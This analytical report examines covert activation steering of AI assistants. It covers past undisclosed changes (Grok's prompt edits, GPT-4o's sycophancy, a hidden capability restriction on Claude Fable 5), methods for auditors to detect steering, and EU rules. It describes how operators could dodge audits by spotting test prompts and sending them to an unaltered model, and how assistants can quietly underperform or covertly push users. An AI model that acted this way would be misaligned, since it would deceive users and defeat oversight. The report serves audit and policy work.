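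A supplier of ready-made steering vectors can influence an assistant without access to the operator's servers if the operator installs those vectors. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) and *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated that shared steering data and tools can be tampered with. A supplier might want to commit sabotage or influence users it could not reach directly, and the operator might be as unaware of this as the public.

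Governments could compel any of these parties, within legal limits. Camargo imagines a state that requires assistants to promote official framings of certain policies while behaving normally on everything else. Some evidence suggests that governments can act quickly against a particular model. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that access to both models stopped on June 12, 2026, after a US export-control directive. That order concerned who could use the models, not what they said, and everyone could see its effect. A secret order to change a model's answers would be much more serious.

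### When operators changed an assistant without notice

Several operators have changed widely used assistants without telling users in advance. There is no evidence that they used steering in the 2025 cases.

The first two Grok incidents involved its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. In February 2025, users found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". They could find it because xAI let anyone read the prompt. Fortune (2025) reports that xAI's Babuschkin blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, and said the company reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out.

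The second change, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics (404 Media, *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?*, 2025). The behaviour lasted a few hours. xAI admitted that someone had bypassed its review process for prompt changes (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*, 2025). Grok's system prompts then went up on GitHub, a public site for sharing code (The Decoder, 2025).

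In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages after a code update accidentally restored old instructions about how to interpret users' posts. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours. In a statement that appears in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI thanked users for reporting the problem and said its cause was "independent of the underlying language model". So the software around the model caused a serious change in the assistant's behaviour.

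The ChatGPT case involved retraining. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o that was much more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, so it didn't announce it proactively. Users soon noticed, and VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports of ChatGPT flattering people and even supporting delusions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, to reduce the problem, and on Monday began a rollback to the old version that took about 24 hours. The new version was in use for up to five days.

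This case is the most relevant to steering because flattery is the kind of broad trait that steering changes most easily. The results of OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. If the company's own tests missed such a large change, a milder one could probably last much longer.

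### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic restricted Claude Fable 5 to limit its help with building advanced AI, such as designing chips or setting up large training runs. The model would still answer such requests, but less effectively than it could. Willison (2026) quotes the original announcement in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The announcement listed "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" as examples of the methods, which leaves open whether Anthropic used steering vectors in the released model. In the revised system card, Anthropic calls the safeguard a "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities".

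Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Users learned of it from a paragraph in the 319-page system card rather than by noticing worse answers. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers and developers objected within hours of the release on June 9. Critics felt that a tool should either do what a user asks or say that it won't.

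Anthropic apologised and switched to a visible safeguard that passes such requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and tells the user. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, says the correction came less than 48 hours after release. It argues that Anthropic had a legitimate goal but made a serious mistake by hiding the restriction.

Anthropic's explanation, reproduced in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), shows how an operator can come to prefer secrecy without wanting to manipulate anyone. People can probe a visible safeguard, so Anthropic would have needed more time to make it robust. A hidden safeguard could be narrower, which let the company release the model quickly and with few mistaken restrictions. The same reasoning could apply to many other safeguards.

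The restriction limited technical help and was not meant to change anyone's beliefs. It is good evidence that a leading developer was willing to alter answers at runtime without telling the user, but weak evidence that any developer would do so for political influence.

All these cases became public because someone disclosed the change, users could read the instructions, or the assistant behaved badly enough for people to complain. A subtle, undisclosed edit would probably not appear in such a list, so we can't use the list to estimate how common hidden edits are, and it isn't evidence that there are many.

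### How much would steering add?

Operators don't need steering to influence people covertly. *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues that tested this. Despite the word "steered" in the title, the experiment didn't edit activations. The 233 participants made decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had one best option and three worse ones. Participants rated the options before and after consulting an AI advisor. One version of the advisor was neutral, another had a hidden objective to promote a worse option, and a third had the same objective plus established influence tactics.

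The two biased advisors made the odds that people preferred the worse option roughly five to eight times higher. The shift was up to 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones. In the financial scenarios, 97.5% of people called the neutral advisor helpful, compared with 86.8% for the advisor that had only a hidden objective and 78.9% for the one that also used influence tactics. Some users may therefore have sensed a problem, but most didn't.

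No published experiment shows an effect of this size from steering. An operator of a recommender has even less need for steering, because it can change the ranking rules directly and users don't see them. Whether steering adds to the risk therefore depends on its practical advantages over these methods.

Steering has little cost advantage over a hidden instruction, which costs almost nothing to write. A steering vector could save a large operator some computing, but probably not enough to determine whether someone attempts covert influence.

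Instructions are usually more precise than steering. An operator can tell a model to mention a certain company only when someone asks about laptops, whereas steering works best on broad traits and often has side effects. Even Anthropic had trouble with runtime changes, since early prototypes of the Fable 5 safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures. But steering gives an operator finer control over the strength of a change, which would help keep it small. Kirk and colleagues also found that steering is harder for users to override.

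An operator can undo steering faster than retraining, which took OpenAI about a day to reverse. The operator could secretly steer a model for the week before an election and then stop, though it could do the same with hidden instructions.

Steering could make the most difference by reducing the number of people who must know about a change to a model. At OpenAI, a retrained model goes through automated tests, expert reviews and a trial with some users before release, so many employees have a chance to ask questions. One person can write a hidden instruction, but any colleague who opens the file can read it. A steering vector is a list of thousands of numbers, and a colleague would have to test it to learn what it does. Someone could label a vector "friendliness" when it also promotes a political view, and a reviewer might believe the label. But adding the vector to a large commercial service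 may require help from several engineers, any of whom could report it.

The added risk also differs between operators. Steering adds little secrecy for a developer that already keeps its weights and prompts secret. It would conceal more at a company that hosts an open model and publishes its system prompt. People caught Grok's February change by reading its prompt, but this company's users could read the whole prompt, examine every weight, and still miss the steering.

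## Could outsiders detect hidden steering?

Outsiders could probably detect strong steering if they could compare an assistant's answers with those of an unsteered version. They could easily miss mild steering, and answers alone can't show whether steering or something else caused a difference. An operator could prove what it ran, and such proofs are starting to require less computation, but outsiders can't produce them without the operator's help.

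### How many answers an auditor needs

A black-box audit uses only a system's inputs and outputs. Suppose an auditor suspects that an operator has steered an assistant towards one side of a debate. The auditor collects answers from two versions, such as the assistant in May and in June, and compares the share that lean that way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs about

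n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² p(1 − p) / d²

independent answers from each version. Here p is the share of answers that lean one way, d is the difference between the versions, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. If the share rises from 50% to 51%, n is about 39,200. If it rises to 55%, about 1,570 answers are enough.

These figures assume that the auditor labels every answer correctly. If a tenth of the labels are wrong at random, a one-point difference looks like 0.8 points, and n rises to about 61,000.

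The auditor may also not know which topic to test. Checking 100 topics at the 5% level would produce about five false alarms even if nothing had changed. The simplest correction is to divide that threshold by 100, to 0.05%. Detecting a five-point shift then takes about 3,700 answers per topic from each version of the model, or 370,000 per version across all 100 topics.

Steering is even harder to detect when it targets particular users. If an operator shifts answers by five points for only 5% of users, the average shift across randomly chosen accounts is a quarter of a point, and an auditor would need about 627,000 answers to detect it. An auditor whose accounts all resembled the targeted users would need only 1,570, but would have to guess who those users were and build accounts with realistic histories. Camargo suggests varying the language, location and past conversations of test accounts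 to look for this kind of steering.

### The missing baseline

Collecting more answers doesn't help an auditor who has nothing to compare them with. If an operator has steered its assistant since launch, outsiders have never seen the unsteered version. A 55% lean in the assistant's answers could come from the training data, users' ratings, a hidden instruction or a steering vector.

Camargo proves that outputs alone can't settle the question. Let P(w) be the probability that the unedited model writes word w next, and let Q(w) be any other set of probabilities for the words that P allows. An operator who adds log(Q(w)/P(w)) to each word's score gets

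P(w) × exp(log(Q(w)/P(w))) = Q(w).

A differently trained model could also produce Q without any edit. The two systems would give the same answers at the same rates, so an outsider couldn't tell them apart however many questions they asked. The same is true of a constant steering vector and the equivalent change to the weights.

An auditor can make some comparisons without the unsteered model, such as comparing the answers different accounts receive, or asking an assistant to compare brand A with brand B and then B with A. If the assistant chooses A in both orders, its preference is consistent, but A may simply be better. The result could still justify asking the operator for an explanation.

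### Tests of served models

Researchers have mostly studied the related problem of whether a company that sells access to a model serves the one it advertises. The company could save money by substituting a smaller model or by storing the weights less precisely (quantization). If the weights are public, auditors can run the original model themselves for comparison.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared answers from such services with answers from the published weights. They counted how many tokens (words or parts of words) two answers had in common at the same positions, and calculated

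distance = (average match within set 1) + (average match within set 2) − 2 × (average match between the sets).

If two answers from the same source match at 20 positions on average, but answers from different sources match at only 17, the distance is 20 + 20 − (2 × 17) = 6. For identical models, it should be close to zero. In simulations with about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test typically detected a changed model about three times in four (median power 77.4%). In summer 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 services that offered Llama models, and testing each service cost less than $1.

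*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports much weaker results with the same test on smaller quantized models, where the test's power stayed below 20%. The paper also describes how a company could evade tests by recognising likely audit questions and sending them to the genuine model. Steering would make such evasion easy, since an operator can switch off a steering vector for any prompt that looks like a test.

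Honest companies also change a model's answers, for example by adding default instructions or adjusting how randomly the model picks words. The test in *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, allows for these changes. It measures how unlikely the claimed model would be to give each answer, corrects for shifts that affect the whole batch, and counts the answers that still look unusual. When a company swapped the model on 10% of 200 requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Its false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 apparently honest services. Two older tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, detected none of the 10% swaps once the researchers calibrated them to allow for the same honest variation.

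That correction could make the test worse at detecting steering. A mild vector applied to every conversation shifts the whole batch, so the test might correct for it as if it were a legitimate choice of settings. The test also almost completely missed one of the swaps it was designed to catch, in which the developer's own platform served an earlier release of the same model.

Word probabilities reveal much more about a model than the words themselves. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent each service the letter "x" every hour and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly, so the researchers compared averages over time. On 290 altered versions of five small models, their method reached an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for model equality testing. It could detect a single step of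 fine-tuning, and an hourly check would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

Over four months, they found 37 suspected changes across 189 services. Two companies replied that they could not share details, and two others did not reply. The method can't identify the cause of a change. Also, only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned probabilities.

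Chauvin and colleagues did not test steering. A vector that acts on every input would probably change the response to "x", but one that acts only on political questions would not, so auditors could track political prompts too. At the same prices, checking 1,000 prompts of 30 tokens every hour would cost about $900 a year. This could catch an operator that started steering just before an election, but not one that had steered from the start.

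A reseller of a commercial model is easier to check because its service can be compared with the developer's own. *KBF* (2026) made this comparison by testing the limits of a model's knowledge, and detected all 155 substitutions without rejecting any of 16 genuine services. The comparison would not reveal steering by the developer, because the developer's own service would be steered too.

### What inside access adds

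A white-box audit gives the auditor access to the weights, the activations or the code that runs the service. An edit made in the serving code won't appear in the weights, but the auditor can run the unedited model with the operator's declared instructions and use its outputs as a baseline to compare with the live service.

Access to the serving code as well would almost remove the sample-size problem, because the auditor could run the same prompt with and without the vector and read the probability of each word. Detecting a rise from 50% to 51% would take one pair of runs instead of 78,400 answers. The auditor would still have to choose prompts that reveal the steering and find the rules that determine which users get which edit.

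Auditors can also use steering to make a model reveal what it would otherwise hide. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports tests on versions of a 70B Llama model that had hidden behaviours and had learned not to disclose them. An automated investigator found the behaviour 42% to 44% of the time without steering, and 83% to 91% when it could steer the model towards honesty. But the behaviours were in the weights, so the result is little evidence of whether auditors could detect a runtime edit.

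An auditor can use a probe to check for a runtime edit directly. In *SteeringFrames* (2026), researchers steered a model with specially trained image frames and probed its activations along the directions they had trained the frames on. At a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary prompts, the probes caught 91% to 100% of the steered ones. Probes along random directions did much worse, so an auditor needs some idea of what the operator is steering towards. Steering could also make a probe less effective. The refusal direction normally separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly (AUC 0.99), but one frame reduced the AUC to 0.55, little better than chance.

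### Logs, inspections and replays

An on-site inspection shows only what is running that day, and an operator could switch a steering vector off before the inspectors arrive. Logs cover the time between visits. Camargo proposes that operators sign a dated log of short fingerprints, called hashes, of the weights, the steering and sampling rules, and the serving code. Changing any of these would change its hash, so a vector added for one week would leave a trace, provided the log matched what was running.

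Inspectors could check the log by replaying past answers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to do this even though models choose words partly at random. The system adds a random number to each word's score and picks the word with the highest total. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so an inspector with the same seed and weights should get nearly the same answer.

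Suppose "costs" scores 2.0 and "benefits" 2.3, and the random numbers added to them are 0.5 and 0.1. The totals are 2.5 and 2.4, so the model should write "costs". If steering adds 0.3 to "benefits", the model writes "benefits" instead, and the auditor sees a mismatch of 0.1, the gap between the original totals. One small mismatch could be a rounding error, but many would be suspicious. In honest runs, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method detected strong quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens, but Karvonen and colleagues did not test it on steering.

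In tests, compressed copies of the activations also revealed the same quantization within two tokens. But these copies don't show how the model generated the text. An operator could write an answer with a steered model, run the unsteered model over the finished text, and hand over the activations from that second run. Replaying the generation with the same seed is harder to fool, but it has to be done by someone the operator trusts with the weights.

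### Proving what was run

Secure hardware can show outsiders what software a server is running. The chip measures the code it loads and signs the result, which outsiders can compare with a measurement of the code that inspectors approved. The loss of speed can be modest. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a loss of 4% to 8% on Nvidia's H100 chips. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found a loss of 1% to 3% on the newer B200 with careful configuration, but 30% to 40% with standard settings. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology.

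Users still have to trust the chipmaker, and the measurement must cover the steering vectors as well as the program that loads them. Camargo points out that even then, the measurement shows only that a certain policy ran, not that the policy was fair.

An operator can use cryptography to prove that a certain set of weights produced a given answer to a given prompt, without outsiders having to trust a chipmaker. The operator first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights. If a runtime edit then changed even one word of an answer, the operator could not produce a valid proof for it.

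Solberg built one such system in *Sable* (2026) and compared it with Anthropic's FlashProve. Xia, Xu and Wang reviewed others, including zkLLM from 2024, in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026). In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), Lim and Yong reduced the work required by proving only a random part of the computation.

| System | Model | Reported speed | What a proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13B | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | One pass through the model |
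| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | A whole reply, including random choices |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401B | About 111 tokens a second | By default, one token after a text of 1,024 |
| Seal, Then Sample | Llama 2, 70B | 1,259 seconds for one short run | 5 of 163 parts |

Xia and colleagues caution that the speeds are only roughly comparable because hardware and security differ. Sable's proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating the text, but costs only 6.4 cents. An auditor could request proofs for a random sample of conversations instead of all of them. If steering had changed 5% of conversations, a sample of 100 would have an over 99% chance of including at least one changed conversation, and the proofs would cost $6.40. The operator would have to finalize its records before learning which conversations the auditor had chosen.

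Partial proofs catch steering less often. Adding a vector at one layer would typically make one of the 163 parts invalid, and Lim and Yong's random sample would have a 3/161 chance (about 1.9%) of including that part. An auditor would need 160 independent audits for a 95% chance of catching it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) cuts the operator's main step to 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof on a 7B model, but relies on weaker assumptions.

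Full proofs have practical limits too. Sable works only with a whole-number version of the model, whose top choice for the next word matches the original's 86.3% of the time. The operator would have to serve that version to users. Sable's proofs also gradually leak the weights, so they suit models whose weights are already public. FlashProve keeps the weights secret, and *FlashProve-Next* (2026) extends the approach to commercial services.

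The deeper limitation, as Lim and Yong write, is that "a commitment binds particular weights, not a marketing name". An operator could write a steering vector into the weights before publishing the commitment, and every proof would still be valid. Hidden instructions could also slant the answers unless the proof covered them. Proofs could therefore show that everyone gets the same model and that it stays the same during an election, but they could not show that the model is free of slant.

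### Asking the model

Outsiders could try simply asking the assistant whether someone is steering it. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, to answer that question. They added vectors for 500 concepts, such as "London", to the models' activations and trained the models to report the steering and name the concept. The training also included unsteered prompts and random vectors, for which the correct answer was no.

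The best model, with 32 billion weights, detected 95.5% of steered trials on 121 concepts it had not seen in training, and named the right concept in 71.2%. Before training, the seven models' detection rates were between 0% and 8%. None of the trained models raised a false alarm on unsteered prompts, but with 125 unsteered trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 2%, which would mean many false reports in a service with millions of users.

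The training worked only for certain edits. One model detected over 90% of vectors at a strength of 2 but almost none at 0.5, which matters because covert steering is likely to be weak. It also missed nearly all vectors that pointed in very different directions from the ones built by subtracting averages, so an operator who knew about the detector could choose a vector it would miss.

Training models to detect steering did not make them less susceptible to it. Rivera and Africa steered five of the models towards wrong answers to factual questions, and the trained versions gave the intended wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals. One reason is that the originals often produced nonsense under strong steering, while the trained versions stayed fluent. Training also damaged other abilities. One model's score on school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Weakening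 the added weights recovered much of that loss but made detection somewhat worse.

A detector like this protects users only if the operator deploys it and lets users see its reports. An operator that wanted to hide its steering could skip the training, tell the model to deny being steered, or delete the model's warnings before users saw them. The method might work better against companies that host someone else's model, because a developer could train an open model to report steering before releasing it, and a careless host might not remove that training.

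Evidence is mixed on whether models can detect steering without being trained to do so. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), steering a 32B model changed its internal signals, but its most likely answer to whether it had been steered was still no. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B distinguished steered from unsteered trials better than chance when steering used the layer and strength that worked best for each model.

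A model that says it is being steered may not have noticed anything. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that steering also made small models more inclined to answer yes to questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. Large models may not have this problem, but *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work in which models detected that something was wrong and then named the wrong concept. A user who asked an ordinary assistant about hidden steering would therefore learn little if it said no, and even if it said yes, they couldn't rely on it to identify what the operator had changed.

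## Who may steer a model used by millions, and what must they disclose?

Even an operator that never edits activations influences its users, because someone chose the training data, the instructions and the ranking rules. Some influence is therefore unavoidable, and people disagree about which deliberate influence is legitimate and who should decide. European law restricts some hidden steering and lets regulators look for it, but neither the European nor the US rules described below require an operator to tell users that it edits activations.

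Suppose a large platform wants people to see more local news, so its engineers steer the recommender until local stories fill 5% of the places in its feeds, up from 2%. Even this seemingly harmless change takes places from other content, and someone has to decide which outlets count as local. A volunteer-run weekly might qualify, but so might a network of sites that a political campaign has made to look like local papers.

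### Who should decide?

The platform could let users decide by offering a slider for local news, set to zero by default. Nobody would be steered without asking, and the slider would disclose the edit. But many people never change their settings, so the platform would still decide for them by choosing the default. Local news also benefits people who don't read it, because a council that expects coverage may behave better. If everyone relies on their neighbours to read the paper, it may close even though most residents wanted to keep it.

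Alternatively, the platform could decide, as newspaper editors do, and publish the principles it follows. Critics could then check its conduct against those principles, and readers who disagreed could move to other platforms, which would make different choices. This works less well when a few companies run the services that most people use. Very different edits could also fit a principle such as "we value original local reporting", and outsiders would struggle to check which one the platform had made.

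The public could decide instead, through a law or a randomly chosen panel of citizens. That would give a say to everyone the edit affects, including people who don't use the platform. But politicians have an interest in how local news covers them, so it would be dangerous to let them set the steering strength or define "local". Consulting the public well is also slow. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* notes that polls usually cover only a few judgments and depend on their wording, while citizens' assemblies take a lot of participants' time. A panel could decide whether to favour local news, but it couldn't approve every edit an operator makes.

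Some people would prefer a neutral platform because it would protect users from an operator whose aims they don't share, but there is no agreed way to measure neutrality. Suppose local outlets publish 30% of the news stories on the platform, make up 20% of its news outlets and get 2% of its clicks. Any of these figures could be called the neutral share. Even the 2% reflects the platform's influence if an earlier version of the recommender rarely showed local stories.

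Neutrality is equally hard to define for an assistant. A neutral assistant could give two parties equal space, give each party space in proportion to its support, or follow the evidence even when it favours one side. A narrower rule, such as requiring the same quality of help for equivalent requests from the left and the right, is easier to test.

None of these positions suits every edit. User choice works well for matters of taste, but public choice suits edits that affect elections better. Whoever decides, it helps to ask whether the edit would still work if the operator announced it. The local news edit would, because the stories would still appear in people's feeds. A paid recommendation disguised as advice would be much less persuasive, and DiGiuseppe and Robison found that even a warning about political bias made a model less persuasive. Safeguards such as Anthropic's hidden restriction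 on Claude Fable 5 are a harder case, but an operator can disclose that a safeguard exists without explaining how to get around it.

### A yardstick from deliberative polls

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging a model's influence by comparing it with the influence of a deliberative poll. In such a poll, researchers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. The method assumes that this is a fair way for people to change their minds, whichever way they move, so it doesn't require first agreeing on what they should believe.

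The benchmark uses 65 policy proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals cover voting reform, climate and energy, taxes and benefits, and how chatbots should behave. Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 US participants and randomly assigned each a topic and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. Participants rated the proposals before and after the conversation. Conversations about the assigned topic lasted about ten minutes on average.

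The models tended to move average opinion in the same direction as deliberation had. This association was statistically significant for both the chatbot proposals and the others, but the travel group showed no such pattern. Individual ratings changed by an average of 0.94 points out of 10 on the general political questions and 1.30 on the chatbot questions. Some of that change is probably noise, since people rarely give exactly the same rating twice.

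The effects on disagreement were less encouraging. The table shows changes on the ten-point scale.

| Measure of disagreement | Deliberative polls | Conversations with models |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of opinion (standard deviation) | −0.13 | +0.10 to +0.11 |
| Gap between average Democrat and Republican | −0.31 | +0.03 |

Deliberation brought the parties closer together, but talking to a model did not. The increase in spread wasn't significantly different from the change in the travel group, so the conversations may not have caused it. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may be more likely than people with opposing views to tell people what they want to hear, but didn't test this.

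The six models had similar effects on opinion, although participants rated some much more highly than others. GPT-5 got the lowest score on most ratings. Users' satisfaction may therefore be a poor guide to how a model is influencing them.

Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge several problems with their benchmark. Someone has to select the briefing materials, so a deliberative poll can't be entirely unbiased. The ideal behind deliberative polling comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data came from Americans. Polls also go out of date, which is why the benchmark leaves out immigration. And a model might give someone a good reason to shift their opinion in the opposite direction from the poll, and the benchmark would then score good influence as bad.

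A model could also do well overall while misleading people on one important issue. Suppose deliberation changed support for four proposals by 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1 points, and an assistant changes it by 0.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.4, so the two sets of changes are perfectly correlated. If a steering vector then adds 0.3 to the assistant's effect on the third proposal, the assistant raises support for a proposal that people liked less after deliberating, but the correlation is still 0.91. An auditor looking for steering would have to examine each proposal separately, which requires many more participants.

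A shift in the average also doesn't show who changed their mind. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring whether deliberation changes the order of people's positions. It uses Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of people who stay in the same order minus the number who swap, divided by the total number of pairs. If three people's ratings go from 2, 5 and 8 to 3, 6 and 9, τ is 1. If they go to 6, 3 and 9 instead, the average rises by the same amount, but τ is only 1/3. In the first case, everyone moved by the same amount, as they might if a steering vector pushed them all the same way. In the second, people seem to have responded differently to what they heard. An auditor could therefore learn something from τ that the average doesn't show, though a high τ wouldn't prove manipulation.

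The Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* suggests including the benchmark's results in model cards, the documents that developers publish about new models. It adds that this would require a continual supply of new deliberative polls. Repeating the test with steered and unsteered versions of one model would show whether an edit moved people away from the results of deliberation. But a score published at launch would not reflect a vector the operator added a month later. It would also not cover the local news edit, which changes what people see rather than what an assistant tells them about a proposal.

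### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

The EU's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since February 2025. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, guidance from a German regulator, lists four conditions that must all hold:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour.
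4. The system causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, bans the technique only if it also appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The article neither mentions activations nor excludes them. An explanatory passage on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya refers to techniques that people are not consciously aware of. That could describe a hidden steering vector, although users can read every word the steered model produces.

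Most steering would probably fall outside the ban because it wouldn't meet the harm condition. Extra local news is unlikely to cause anyone significant harm. Kirk and colleagues' warm assistant increased attachment but had no measurable effect on emotional or social health. A vector that led customers to buy ruinous investments would be a much stronger case for applying the ban. Political steering is harder to classify, because a changed opinion isn't necessarily a decision, and a regulator would have to show that a changed vote caused someone significant harm.

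The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone. This could matter for accidental side effects, such as a cheerful assistant giving more left-leaning policy answers. But the article uses the phrase "purposefully manipulative", so an operator could argue that the ban doesn't cover accidents.

The ban doesn't require operators to report anything. Article 50 of the Act requires companies to tell people that they are talking to an AI, but not whether someone has steered it. Enforcement therefore depends on complaints, whistleblowers and investigations.

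The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, strengthens investigations. It makes the AI Office, part of the European Commission, solely responsible for supervising most assistants whose provider also developed the underlying model. The same applies to AI systems built into very large platforms, which would probably include the local news recommender. The AI Office can:

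- order a company to give it access to a system and explain how it works
- order the company to keep relevant data and documents
- inspect premises, copy records and question staff
- appoint independent experts and auditors
- impose fines, and daily penalties until a company cooperates

These powers would allow white-box audits that outsiders cannot do alone. The fine for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But an order to keep data can't recover a vector that the operator has already deleted. The AI Office also needs some reason to investigate, and users have little to complain about when the steering is mild.

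A company that steers someone else's open model usually falls outside the AI Office's exclusive remit, so a national authority would supervise it. That authority might have less technical expertise, even though the company could conceal an edit by appearing to run the published weights unchanged.

### The code of practice for advanced models

The AI Act also places duties on developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind assistants. The European Commission describes its code of practice as a voluntary way for them to show that they comply. Companies that don't sign must show compliance another way. Meta said in 2025 that it would not sign. The code's drafters assumed that the safety chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

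That chapter, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists harmful manipulation among the risks that signatories must always assess. Its definition fits hidden steering better than the ban does, because it covers the strategic distortion of beliefs as well as behaviour across large populations, particularly "where individuals are unaware of or cannot reasonably detect such influence". But under the chapter, companies assess their own models, which works better for misuse by customers than for manipulation by the company itself.

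Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the AI Office a report that includes the model's intended behaviour, safety measures and system prompt. The chapter's definition of a system prompt doesn't include steering vectors, so a company could hand over the complete prompt without mentioning a vector. If the vector is a safety measure, as with Claude Fable 5, the company has to describe it in the report.

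Signatories must update the report if a change materially undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. If the change is deliberate, they must update the report before releasing it. Adding a strong partisan vector to a leading assistant should require an update, because the chapter's examples include material changes in a model's tendencies. A company could argue that a one-point shift in answers isn't material, even if it affects hundreds of thousands of people. An edit that promotes local news would almost certainly not require an update.

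Under the code, evaluators have a better chance than ordinary users of finding an edit. Signatories must give evaluators adequate access, including to activations where appropriate, and must normally involve independent evaluators as well as their own staff. Signatories must also let some outside evaluators test the version of the model with the fewest safety measures. That version could serve as a partial baseline, though it might still contain a vector the company added for commercial reasons.

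The AI Office gets the full report, while the public gets at most a summary, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Serious incidents have separate reporting deadlines, such as 15 days for serious harm to someone's mental health. These deadlines start only once the company knows its model was involved, so they do little to reveal steering that nobody has noticed.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, get access to a model and have it recalled, whether or not the developer has signed the code.

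### The Digital Services Act and recommenders

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, comes closest to requiring public disclosure of the local news edit. Article 27 requires a platform to explain the main parameters of its recommender in its terms and conditions. The explanation must include the most significant criteria for what users see and the reasons for their relative importance. If being local became one of those criteria, the platform would have to disclose it, whether it used steering or an ordinary ranking rule. But it wouldn't have to mention activations, and it could argue that a rise from 2% to 5% was too small to make local news a main parameter.

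Articles 34 to 40 add duties for very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess each year the risks their services pose to elections, public debate and media pluralism, and must do so again before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must also reduce the risks they find and pay for a yearly independent audit. A secret edit that favoured one party's news outlets would clearly belong in such an assessment. The local news edit might too, since it could help or harm media pluralism depending on which outlets count as local.

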